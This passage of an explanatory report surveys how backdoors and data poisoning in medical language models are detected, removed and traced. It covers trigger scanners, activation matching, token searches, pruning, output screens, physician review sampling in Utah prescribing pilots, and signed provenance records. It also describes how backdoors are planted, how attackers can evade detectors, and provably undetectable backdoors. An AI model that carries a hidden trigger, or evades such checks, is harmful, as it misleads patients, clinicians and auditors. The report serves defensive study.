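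Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors, because they chose the telltale words in advance. They also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. When the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, the telltale words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which also ranked high for the clean models. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger phrase just as high in a clean model that had seen the phrase during training but had no backdoor. Comparing weights can show what a model has learned to recognise or talk about, but somebody still has to test whether a candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour.

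### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare internal activity instead of weights. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it until its activity matches the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the remaining differences over all layers:

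$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activity in layer $\ell$ at the end of prompt *x*. The matching prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. A large difference marks a prompt on which the suspect model does something the clean model never learned.

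The method can work without the exact trigger if related prompts also stand out. One test model quoted a villain whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter in general showed the largest difference of 518 groups, even though it did not activate the backdoor. An auditor who started with the largest differences would quickly have a good lead.

The triggers stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models, but an auditor wouldn't know the triggers, so a better test is how well the ranked list of 518 prompt groups points towards them. The eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is the best possible top ten and a random order scores about 0.02. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which helps. A clinical auditor could do the same by writing groups of prompts about every drug, clinic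 and insurance plan of interest.

If the trigger is a meaningless code, it has no related prompts, so this method is unlikely to lead an auditor to it. The method is also poorly suited to bias that needs no trigger. If a model gives biased vaccine advice to everyone, some of the matching prompts will probably concern vaccines, and the clean model will learn the bias along with everything else. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each audit takes roughly as much computing as a short fine-tuning run.

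### Microsoft's scanner

If no clean version of the model is available, the defender has to find the trigger from the suspect model alone. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built for this. The scanner is based on the observation that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples.

The scanner begins by drawing out memorised text. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and the model continues with a message of its own. Repeating this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word yields 510 texts, many of them close copies of training examples. Depending on the type of model, the trigger was present in 42% to 95% of them on average. (A model fine-tuned on real records might reproduce patients' details at this stage, so a hospital should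 run it only on secure machines.)

Next, the scanner removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar texts, and keeps the strings that recur within the largest group. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

It then places each candidate in front of a few test prompts and measures three signatures of a trigger:

- **Attention.** In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
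- **Entropy.** The model's output becomes more predictable. If two next words are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69, but if one of them has a probability of 99%, it falls to 0.06.
- **Divergence.** The answer that the model gave without the candidate becomes improbable.

A weighted sum of the three gives each candidate *x* a loss, averaged over the test prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x)$$

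The scanner ranks the candidates by this loss and keeps the ten with the lowest loss. Finally, it adds each one to simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a candidate makes the answers to different questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a hateful phrase after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five misses on the first task, the trigger was either lost during the search for recurring strings or not among the final ten candidates.

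All 41 models had the same trigger and the same hateful phrase, so they are less varied than one might expect of so many models. Half of their training examples were poisoned, far more than an attacker needs, and a model is more likely to memorise an example it sees in so many variations. Haselhorst and colleagues used the trigger in only about 5% of their training examples, and found that only one of 512 samples from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor.

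The 13 clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, it would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. At a 5% rate, a hospital group that scanned 1,000 downloaded models, one of them poisoned, would get about 50 false alarms.

The scanner did not always need to find the exact trigger, because some strings that bore little resemblance to it still activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that substitute words activated the backdoors it examined.

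The scanner is meant for fixed phrases, such as a clinic's name. It can't find a writing style or a topic, because neither leaves a recurring string. Its last step also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. For the second task, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the test of similar answers with a security check of the code and adjusted the weights in the loss. A summariser that omits physiotherapy at one clinic would still answer questions about France normally, so an insurer would have to write its own test, using notes that include treatments the summary ought to mention.

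### A thousand suspects and a list of words

For *ToxScreen*, the largest test of trigger searches, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters each. The defender has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, call harmful requests safe, write negative answers, or disparage a particular person.

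Gradient search never recovered a planted trigger. This method starts with arbitrary text and repeatedly swaps tokens, calculating which swaps would make the bad output more likely. It found text that made the models misbehave, but only generic jailbreaks, which can overcome a model's refusals even without a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simple search. They added about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

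But the look-up shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is on the list. They had put the planted trigger there themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training, whereas a real auditor would know neither the trigger nor its position. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a random list of 24,000 has only about a 19% chance of including any particular one. An auditor could try the whole vocabulary with about five times as many tests, but if the trigger were two tokens long, there would be about 16 billion pairs to try.

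Even recognizing the trigger sometimes failed. In one backdoored model, 97% of random tokens also made it call harmful requests safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from them. In another, the typical random token bypassed refusals 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such fragility as a warning in itself, since a model that almost any word can disrupt is unfit for use whether or not somebody tampered with it.

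They also found that a backdoor triggered by references to Joe Biden responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time, so an auditor who tests one drug may notice a backdoor tied to a similar drug. Most general test scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of a clean model's, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points. Detecting that shift requires a clean model trained in the same way, which this defender does not have.

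Knowing how a model misbehaves may help more in finding the trigger when the trigger is a meaning rather than an arbitrary string. Qin, Hua and colleagues used a model's internal activity to work back from a known behaviour to the condition that activates it. Their method worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

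### Testing a model through questions alone

A hospital that rents a model through a vendor's website cannot see the model's weights or internal activity, so it cannot use any of the weight comparisons. ICLScan is one method for this situation. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, because poisoned models tend to do so more easily. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested ICLScan on four types of model, it detected between 0% and 67% of the poisoned ones if they supplied the attacker's exact output, and none if they did not.

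BAIT did better, scoring 43% to 92% on the three types of model for which it finished within a day. It tries to reconstruct the attacker's output from the probabilities of successive words, which many vendors do not reveal, and it only works if that output is always the same.

The customer can still test likely triggers directly. In an invented example, the insurer takes 20 notes for patients who finished physiotherapy and copies each one under 500 different clinic names, changing nothing else. The model then summarises all 10,000 notes. If it normally leaves out the physiotherapy 5% of the time, it should do so in about one of the 20 summaries for each clinic. If a clinic's name is a trigger with a 90% success rate, the model would leave out the physiotherapy in about 18. Ordinary errors would almost never produce even ten omissions for the same clinic, so the poisoned name would be obvious.

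This test is much more powerful than a random sample of real notes, in which the trigger may not appear at all. The insurer has to guess that a clinic's name might be a trigger, but not which clinic's. It could repeat the test for drugs, plans and dates, but combinations quickly become too numerous to test: 500 clinics, 200 drugs and 50 plans make five million. The test would miss a trigger that is a meaningless code, because no such list would include it. It would also miss a bias that affects every note, because omissions would rise for all clinics alike.

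### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Attackers who know how a detector works can often weaken it. As Khilar summarizes the result, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor in some simple two-layer networks so that no efficient auditor can detect it, even with access to all the weights.

"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable time and either raises an alarm or does not. Then

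$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{tampered}) = \text{alarm}] - \Pr[D(\text{clean}) = \text{alarm}]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is so small that it makes no practical difference. A test that raises an alarm for 1% of clean networks therefore also does so for about 1% of tampered ones, and is no better than a lottery. No method could recover the trigger either, because anyone who found it could use it to prove that the backdoor exists.

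The proof assumes that the networks contain a layer of random numbers and that the attacker constructs the weights directly, as a dishonest vendor could. The attacker hides the backdoor by choosing numbers that only look random. Finding the hidden pattern would require solving mathematical problems known as continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve them, but nobody has proved it. The language models that hospitals use are far larger than these networks and have a different design.

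Khilar cites later work that extends results of this kind to image-recognition networks, and to a class of deeper networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail. In theory, an auditor may still be able to detect a backdoor planted by a dishonest data supplier. Khilar describes an argument by Kaneko that ordinary training can only install a trigger that the model can learn from examples, and that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any such trigger.

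If Kaneko is right, the impossibility result limits what a hospital can conclude about a finished model from an untrusted vendor, but does not guarantee that an attacker who only poisons training data will go undetected. Despite the result, a hospital that has the exact original file can always detect changes to the weights by comparing the two files, though it may not be able to tell what the changes do.

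### Removing a backdoor

If a hospital finds a backdoor but still has a clean base model and trustworthy data, it can retrain the model. Removal methods are for cases where retraining is impossible or too expensive.

Pruning deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer of them than the model's general abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tested five pruning methods. When they removed half the attention heads, the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%. Removing half the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. In both cases the models kept about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

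For backdoors that turned answers negative, similar pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 46% to 26%, but the MMLU score fell from 58% to about 44%. Guessing would score 25% on this test, so the models lost around 40% of their score above chance, while the backdoor still worked more than half as often as before. When Hughes and colleagues deleted 90% of the network, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, possibly because the model that judged the answers misclassified garbled text as negative. A medical model damaged to either degree would be unusable in a hospital.

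*Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* targets the individual units that matter most to the backdoor, which should do less damage than deleting whole parts of the network. Those units are hard to find. Khilar restored the original value of every weight in which the method had looked for the trigger, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Those weights contained a trace of the trigger but did not make it work. Antoun and colleagues had seen the same in Gaperon, where features that detected the French trigger often did not control the switch to French.

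Yang and colleagues tried to weaken the malicious adapters by shrinking their weights until they resembled those of a clean adapter. The share of patients for whom the model ordered an X-ray fell from 100% to 72%, but most of the other biases changed less. They meant to shrink large weights more than small ones, but their formula does the reverse for positive weights and would shrink weights near zero by less than 2%, so it may contain an error.

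Unlearning is meant to remove particular things a model has learned without retraining it from scratch. Backdoor token unlearning (BTU) looks for words whose internal representations changed abnormally during training on the suspect data, and neutralises them. In the *SCOUT* tests, BTU cut the success rate of the "fever" attack from 69–96% to 25–42%. The attack that used the invented app's name still succeeded 65–73% of the time. BTU requires the poisoned training data, so a hospital that has only the downloaded model cannot use it.

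Removal is much easier once the defender knows the trigger. Khilar removed the backdoor with a small edit to the weights, built using a token that the method had recovered. A hospital could also train the model on correct answers to notes that contain the trigger. Training against a guessed trigger is riskier. In 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, training models not to misbehave on prompts designed to provoke misbehavior made the backdoors harder to detect.

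A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger can try to remove the backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this method on the grounds that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time, which suggests that the mechanisms overlap somewhat, but not enough for a defender to rely on.

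To check whether a backdoor had really been removed, Huang and colleagues also trained their agents to announce each trigger they recognised before carrying out the harmful task. In some cases an agent still announced the trigger but no longer carried out the task. A test that counted only harmful actions would have classed this as a successful removal, although the model could still recognise the trigger and further training might connect it to a harmful action again.

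## Catching harmful outputs while the system runs

A hospital can test a model thoroughly before use and still miss a backdoor because nobody thought of the trigger. Once the model is in service, it receives records that contain the trigger. Output checks can then catch the harmful results even if nobody knows what the trigger is, as long as the checks can detect a wrong answer.

### Looking up medical claims

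Alber and colleagues, who poisoned models with false medical articles, also built a screen for what such models write (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*). It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as three-part statements, such as "metformin, may treat, diabetes". Theirs was BIOS, which software had compiled from PubMed papers. They reduced it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 statements. The screen has four steps:

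1. GPT-4 rewrites each medical claim in a passage as a three-part statement.
2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches matches each part to the closest term in the graph, so "lung cancer" leads to "lung carcinoma".
3. The screen looks for the matched statement in the graph and flags the claim if it is missing.
4. If the claim contains a negation, the screen reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no statement that aspirin does treat it.

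The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). Together these give the F1 score of 85.7%:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.803 \times 0.919}{0.803 + 0.919} = 0.857$$

The screen's 80% precision depends on what share of the test passages were harmful. Its accuracy, the share of all passages it classified correctly, was 78.1%. These figures are consistent only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful and the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

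In a working hospital, harmful outputs would be much rarer. If a share π of outputs is harmful, and the screen flags a share *r* of the harmful ones and *f* of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this formula to the screen and to a version in which people extracted the claims by hand. The published figures imply that *f* is about 22% for the version with hand-extracted claims. The 7% row is close to the error rate that TechSpot reported for the study's most lightly poisoned model.

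| Harmful outputs | Flags that are right, GPT-4 extraction | Flags that are right, extraction by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 80% | 91% |
| 7% | 11% | 24% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

If 100 of 10,000 outputs were harmful, the automatic screen would flag about 5,700, only 92 of them correctly. No hospital could have clinicians read all the flagged outputs. The screen is more useful for clearing outputs, since only 8 of the roughly 4,300 unflagged ones would be harmful.

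Most of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph. The screen made almost no mistakes when Alber and colleagues tested it on statements from the graph and shuffled false ones. Extracting claims by hand raised the claim-level F1 score only from 80.5% to 83.3%. They also tried UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies, but it recognised only about 11% of true, harmless claims. With any graph, the screen would flag true statements about a newly approved drug, because the graph would not yet contain them.

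Gaps in the graph can also let false reassurance through. If the graph doesn't list a drug's side effect, the screen accepts a claim that the drug doesn't cause it.

The screen also checks general medical knowledge rather than facts about the patient. It would pass "Ibuprofen may treat pain" because the claim is true, even though ibuprofen can be dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. It would also miss the insurer's summariser leaving out seven weeks of physiotherapy, because an omission gives it no false claim to look up.

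### Asking again in different words

Another check is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues trained models to advise against the Covid-19 vaccine and to recommend a dangerous drug pair, then had GPT-4o paraphrase the test prompts. Paraphrasing lowered the attack's average success rate across their tasks by about 43 percentage points for the poisoned GPT-4o and by 17 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

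The attack used the same wording in training and testing, so the models had probably tied the bad advice partly to that wording. When the researchers also trained the models on paraphrased prompts, paraphrasing the test prompts lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 points for GPT-4o and raised it by 1 point for Llama. Paraphrasing is therefore a weak check against an attacker who has trained the model on paraphrased prompts.

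A paraphrase in neutral language might remove a trigger such as an angry tone or a meaningless code. But a faithful paraphrase of a clinical note has to keep the drug names, and often the clinic's name, so it would not disable a backdoor triggered by either. A hospital would also need to know how often a clean model changes its answer when someone rewords the question before it could use changed answers as an alarm.

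### Comparing several models

A hospital could also give the same record to several models and investigate where they disagree. This avoids asking one model to judge another's answer, a task at which GPT-4 failed almost completely in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

Abtahi and colleagues propose a system of this kind called MEDLEY, which runs models from different vendors, or successive versions of one model, side by side and shows clinicians the minority answers as well as the majority one. For a model that advises clinicians, they suggest comparing GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and specialised medical models. If one vendor's model disagrees with the others, that model is suspect. If all the current models agree but differ from older versions, the cause may be a change in medical practice.

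Disagreement between models is weak evidence of poisoning on its own, because even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. MEDLEY would measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients.

An invented example shows why the pattern of disagreements matters. Two clean summarisers disagree about physiotherapy in 4% of 100,000 notes. An attacker then makes one of them omit the physiotherapy from 90 of the 100 notes that name a certain clinic. Total disagreements rise from 4,000 to about 4,090, which nobody would notice, but disagreements at that clinic rise from about four to at least 90.

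Models from different vendors may disagree much more than this, as the unaltered models in the study by Yang and colleagues did about the vaccine, so a small implanted bias would not stand out.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs and training data are unlikely to share a weakness. That is reasonable for models bought separately, but a hospital that fine-tunes them all on the same poisoned records could give them the same backdoor. Comparing a model with its older versions also cannot reveal a backdoor that was there from the first version.

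Nobody has tested MEDLEY as a defence against poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues label every configuration "unvalidated" and say they have not assessed how much computing it would need or whether it would be practical in a clinic. They also leave open how many false alarms it would raise. Free text is harder to compare because two good summaries of the same note will differ in wording. Software would first have to extract the facts from each, and it could make mistakes in doing so.

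### Fixed rules

Ordinary software can enforce some limits whatever a model recommends. For example, a standard drug-interaction checker would stop the combination of ibuprofen and warfarin that Yang and colleagues trained their models to recommend. It would do so for every patient, even if no one knew why the model suggested the pair.

Utah has several pilots that let AI systems prescribe within set limits. Nolla Health's acne app can choose from only eight creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026). August AI's system, which refills existing prescriptions, checks each request against pharmacy data and screens for drug interactions. It may not start a new drug or change a dose (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

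Rules of this kind limit the damage, but an attacker can still do harm without breaking them. A tampered acne app could favour one company's gel among the eight permitted treatments. No interaction rule forbids an unnecessary CT scan or advice against a vaccine.

Abtahi and colleagues recommend designing models so that rules can catch more of their errors. Their example is Dynasmile, a program for orthodontists that reduces a video of a patient's smile to 13 points on the face and 8 measurements. A rule would catch an anatomically impossible measurement immediately, but it would miss a wrong measurement within the normal range.

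A rule also has to work independently of the model. If an interaction checker reads the patient's drugs from a summary, and a tampered model has left out warfarin, the checker will miss any interaction with warfarin. The checker should read the original medication list instead. Similarly, the insurer could catch summaries that omit physiotherapy with a simple program that searches the doctor's note for words such as "physiotherapy" and holds the claim if the note mentions it but the summary doesn't. The insurer can only write such rules for omissions it has thought of.

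### How many cases to review

Having people review a random sample is the most general check, because a clinician can notice kinds of error that nobody anticipated. But the sample has to include a case with the trigger. If the trigger appears in a share *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* includes at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a trigger that appears in one case in 1,000, this gives:

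| Cases reviewed | Chance of including the trigger |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 250 | 22% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

These are upper limits on the chance of catching the backdoor, since the trigger does not always work and reviewers miss some errors.

### Utah's review schedule

Nolla's pilot, which began in October 2026, has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software scores their acne, then uses the score and their medical history to pick one of eight treatments. That choice doesn't require a generative model, and neither HealthDay nor KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says whether any part of the system is one, but the sampling arithmetic is the same either way.

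According to HealthDay, a physician checks every prescription in advance for the app's first 100 patients. For the next 400, the app prescribes on its own and a physician checks afterwards. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, although KDXU reports in *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* that this review is weekly.

If a trigger appeared in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 9.5% chance of it appearing before the app began to prescribe without prior approval, and a 39% chance of it appearing before full review ended. In the last stage, when a random 10% of cases are reviewed, an average of nine patients with the trigger would go unreviewed before a physician saw the first one. That average doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is, but a rarer trigger would take longer to reach a physician.

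Early review also cannot catch a behaviour that starts later. A date-triggered backdoor, like the one in SilentCall, could stay inactive for all of the first 500 patients. A hospital with a similar schedule would do better to continue some review throughout and return to full review whenever the vendor changes the model.

Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, its chief medical advisor told KSL. A test of that size would almost certainly include a trigger that appears in one case in 1,000, provided the test cases resembled Utah's patients. But according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, the company says the system agreed with doctors in just over 96% of cases in internal tests. At that rate, 10,000 cases would produce up to 400 disagreements, and a backdoor with that trigger might account for ten of them.

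Nolla must report to the state how often its system agrees with the reviewing physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. A trigger present in 0.1% of cases could lower the agreement rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The stakes are low in this pilot because the most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for drugs that can kill.

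An older Utah pilot uses Doctronic's system to renew existing prescriptions. The law firm Dinsmore calls the system a chatbot, so it is closer to the generative models discussed here. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it suggested and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9% (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). At that rate, a physician who reviewed 250 renewals would want more information about roughly 22, and could easily overlook a single renewal caused by a backdoor among the rest.

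One advantage of Doctronic's schedule is that it covers each class of drug separately. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class before the system can renew drugs in that class without a physician's review. If the trigger were a class of drug, even a rarely prescribed one, all 250 reviews for that class would contain it. An insurer could similarly review claims from every clinic. If it receives equal numbers of claims from 1,000 clinics and one clinic's name is the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 claims has a 63% chance of including that clinic, while a sample of one claim from each clinic is certain to include it.

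### Audits by clinic and patient group

An audit can also compare results across groups of cases instead of judging each case alone. Suppose each of the 1,000 clinics sends the insurer 100 notes a year about patients who finished physiotherapy, and the summariser normally leaves the physiotherapy out of 5% of its summaries. The clinic whose name is the trigger would have about 90 omissions. If the auditor investigates every clinic with 20 or more, chance alone would almost never cause a false alarm at any of the others.

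Weaker effects take far more data to detect. Distinguishing a 7% omission rate in one patient group from a 5% rate in another would take about 2,200 notes from each group. For a small minority or a rare disease, collecting that many could take years.

A difference between groups also does not prove tampering. Abtahi and colleagues warn that investigators could mistake a backdoor aimed at one group for a familiar health disparity. Investigators could equally mistake a disparity for a backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues recall that a race adjustment in a standard estimate of kidney function delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022, although no attacker was involved. The auditor should therefore have clinicians reread original records from the affected group. If the model's outputs are wrong, the hospital has to correct them whatever the cause.

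When many hospitals use the same vendor's model, each may see too few cases to notice a pattern. If a trigger reaches two patients a year at each of 50 hospitals, no hospital will learn much from its own figures, but together they have 100 cases a year. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that national authorities in the European Health Data Space, a planned network of health data systems across the EU, could look for anomalies jointly.

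### Does privacy law stand in the way?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, including HIPAA (US health privacy) and the GDPR (EU data protection), make poisoning harder to detect. In their scenario, recruited patients recite false histories, and a hospital could expose the scheme only by comparing the visits of many identifiable people. They say that most institutions avoid such large-scale analysis for fear of breaking the rules. A hospital might also need evidence of an attack before it could justify the analysis needed to find that evidence.

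They concede that both laws permit using data for health care operations and legitimate security purposes. They describe the obstacles as operational hurdles "rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

The argument is also weaker when applied to auditing a model than to finding fake patients. An insurer already holds the claims it decides and can count omissions at each clinic without singling out any patient. Hospitals that pool their results can share counts instead of records, although very small counts can sometimes identify a person.

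Outside auditors can work with de-identified records, which have names and other identifying details removed. Under the contract for the acne pilot, Nolla generally may not sell or transfer patients' data to third parties, but it may give the data to state regulators and to auditors the state has vetted, as long as individual records are de-identified (Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)).

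De-identifying notes before an audit can hide a backdoor. The notes in MIMIC-III, for example, contain placeholders instead of real names. If a clinic's name were the trigger and an auditor ran the insurer's summariser on notes where a placeholder had replaced that name, the summaries would look normal. The insurer can avoid this by running the model on the original notes and only then replacing each clinic's name with a code. The auditor could then see that the summaries kept omitting physiotherapy for patients of clinic 417, without knowing which clinic that was.

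## Provenance records, signatures and legal duties

When an audit shows that a summariser keeps leaving out physiotherapy for one clinic's patients, investigators need to know which model file produced the summaries and what it was built from. Provenance is a verifiable record of where data or weights came from and what people did to them. Most such records rely on two established cryptographic tools, the hash and the digital signature.

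### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one of a model's billions of weights flips about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, and trying files at random would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

A hash printed on a web page is only as trustworthy as the page, because someone who can replace a model there can probably replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives everyone the public one. For a file *m* with hash $H(m)$, signing and checking work like this:

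$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(m)), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(m), s) = \text{valid or invalid}$$

Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, so a valid signature proves that someone with that key signed this exact file and that the file has not changed since. Verifying the signature does not test whether the file's contents are true.

The person checking a signature also has to know whose key made it. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties each signature to an account such as an email address. In the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user checking a model states which identity should have signed it. The makers of PoisonGPT, for example, could have validly signed their rigged model as "EleuterAI". A program that accepted any valid signature would have let the model through, but one that expected EleutherAI's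 signature would have rejected it.

### One model, from dataset to hospital

In a hypothetical example, a vendor fine-tunes a summariser for a hospital on 5,000 pairs of notes and summaries. The company that supplied the pairs has altered 100 of the summaries to omit physiotherapy for one clinic's patients.

The supplier delivers the data with a signed manifest, which lists every file and its hash. The vendor recomputes the hashes and they match, so nobody swapped or damaged a file after the supplier signed. This check would expose tampering by an outsider in transit, but it doesn't detect the 100 false summaries because they were already in the data when the supplier signed the manifest.

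The vendor trains the model on a cloud service, which then signs a record containing the hashes of the base model, the dataset manifest, the training code and the finished weights. Software engineers call this signed record a build attestation. The best-known rules for build attestations are SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google (2023) proposed applying to machine-learning models. At SLSA's lowest build level, a record only has to exist. At the next level, the service that runs the build must sign it, and at the third, the service must also prevent the developer from forging it.

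The training record proves that the cloud service vouches for these inputs and this result, but the hospital can't easily confirm independently that the inputs produced the result. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and get a file with the same hash. But two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights, because graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and even a tiny difference changes the hash completely. An accurate record can also describe a poisoned training run, as this one does.

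Next, the vendor signs the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for this called OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers a list of every file in the model and its hash. The files can include settings and datasets as well as weights. The signature is a separate file, so the vendor doesn't have to repackage the model.

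This signature exposes any later edit to the weights, even a change to a single fact. It also stops a thief who steals the password to the vendor's download page but not the means of signing. But if an employee edits the weights before the vendor signs them, the edited model gets a valid signature. An attacker could also offer the hospital an older version with a known fault, since its signature is still valid.

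Finally, the hospital's software recomputes the hashes whenever it loads the model, and does not start if any differ from the vendor's signed list. This proves that the files on the hospital's computer are the ones the vendor signed. The check does not cover anything missing from the list, such as an adapter the hospital adds later or a system prompt like the one somebody altered at xAI. If the hospital compresses the model to make it faster, the vendor's signature no longer matches, so the hospital has to test and sign its own version. A hospital that rents a model through a website cannot run this check because it does not have the files.

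All four checks succeed, but the summariser still omits physiotherapy for the clinic's patients. Once somebody notices the omission, the hospital can follow the training record to the dataset manifest, and from there to the 100 files and a signature that the supplier would find hard to disown.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so users can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Versions for AI also list models and datasets. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for both.

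Suppose ten vendors bought data from the same dishonest supplier. If one finds the false summaries and publishes the dataset's hash, the other nine can search their bills of materials for it and learn which products to retrain. Without bills of materials, they might have to search old invoices and ask former employees.

A bill of materials is only the vendor's own declaration, and the vendor can leave out a dataset by accident or on purpose. A signature on the bill shows who wrote it but not whether it is complete. Merged models are especially hard to document because the models they combine may come from people who never published any record of their training data.

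Model signatures and bills of materials are not yet well integrated. Maruseac and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that OMS would later support custom information fields. They said they were working with the Coalition for Secure AI to add details such as training data sources and hardware. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), approved that September, also aims to make such records tamper-proof.

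### Proving which data a model was trained on

Anyone who relies on a training record has to trust whoever signed it. Some researchers are trying to replace that trust with evidence that outsiders can check.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer save copies of the weights at intervals during training. A checker with access to the data then reruns some of the training between copies and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. A model also temporarily fits data better just after training on it, so if the developer claims to have used a batch of notes at a certain point and the saved weights show no such improvement, the claim is doubtful.

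Spot checks catch large deceptions more reliably than small ones. If training is divided into 100 stretches and the checker reruns five at random, a developer who added poisoned examples to only one stretch has a 95% chance that it won't be rerun. Rerunning everything would catch more, but it takes as much computation as the original training.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids rerunning the training. The developer provides a mathematical proof that a stated training procedure, applied to data with a stated hash, produced the model's weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the data, which suits patients' records, but generating it is slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters and 16 examples per step. At that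 speed, one pass through 5,000 examples would take 78 hours, and a language model with 8 billion parameters is 800 times larger than that network.

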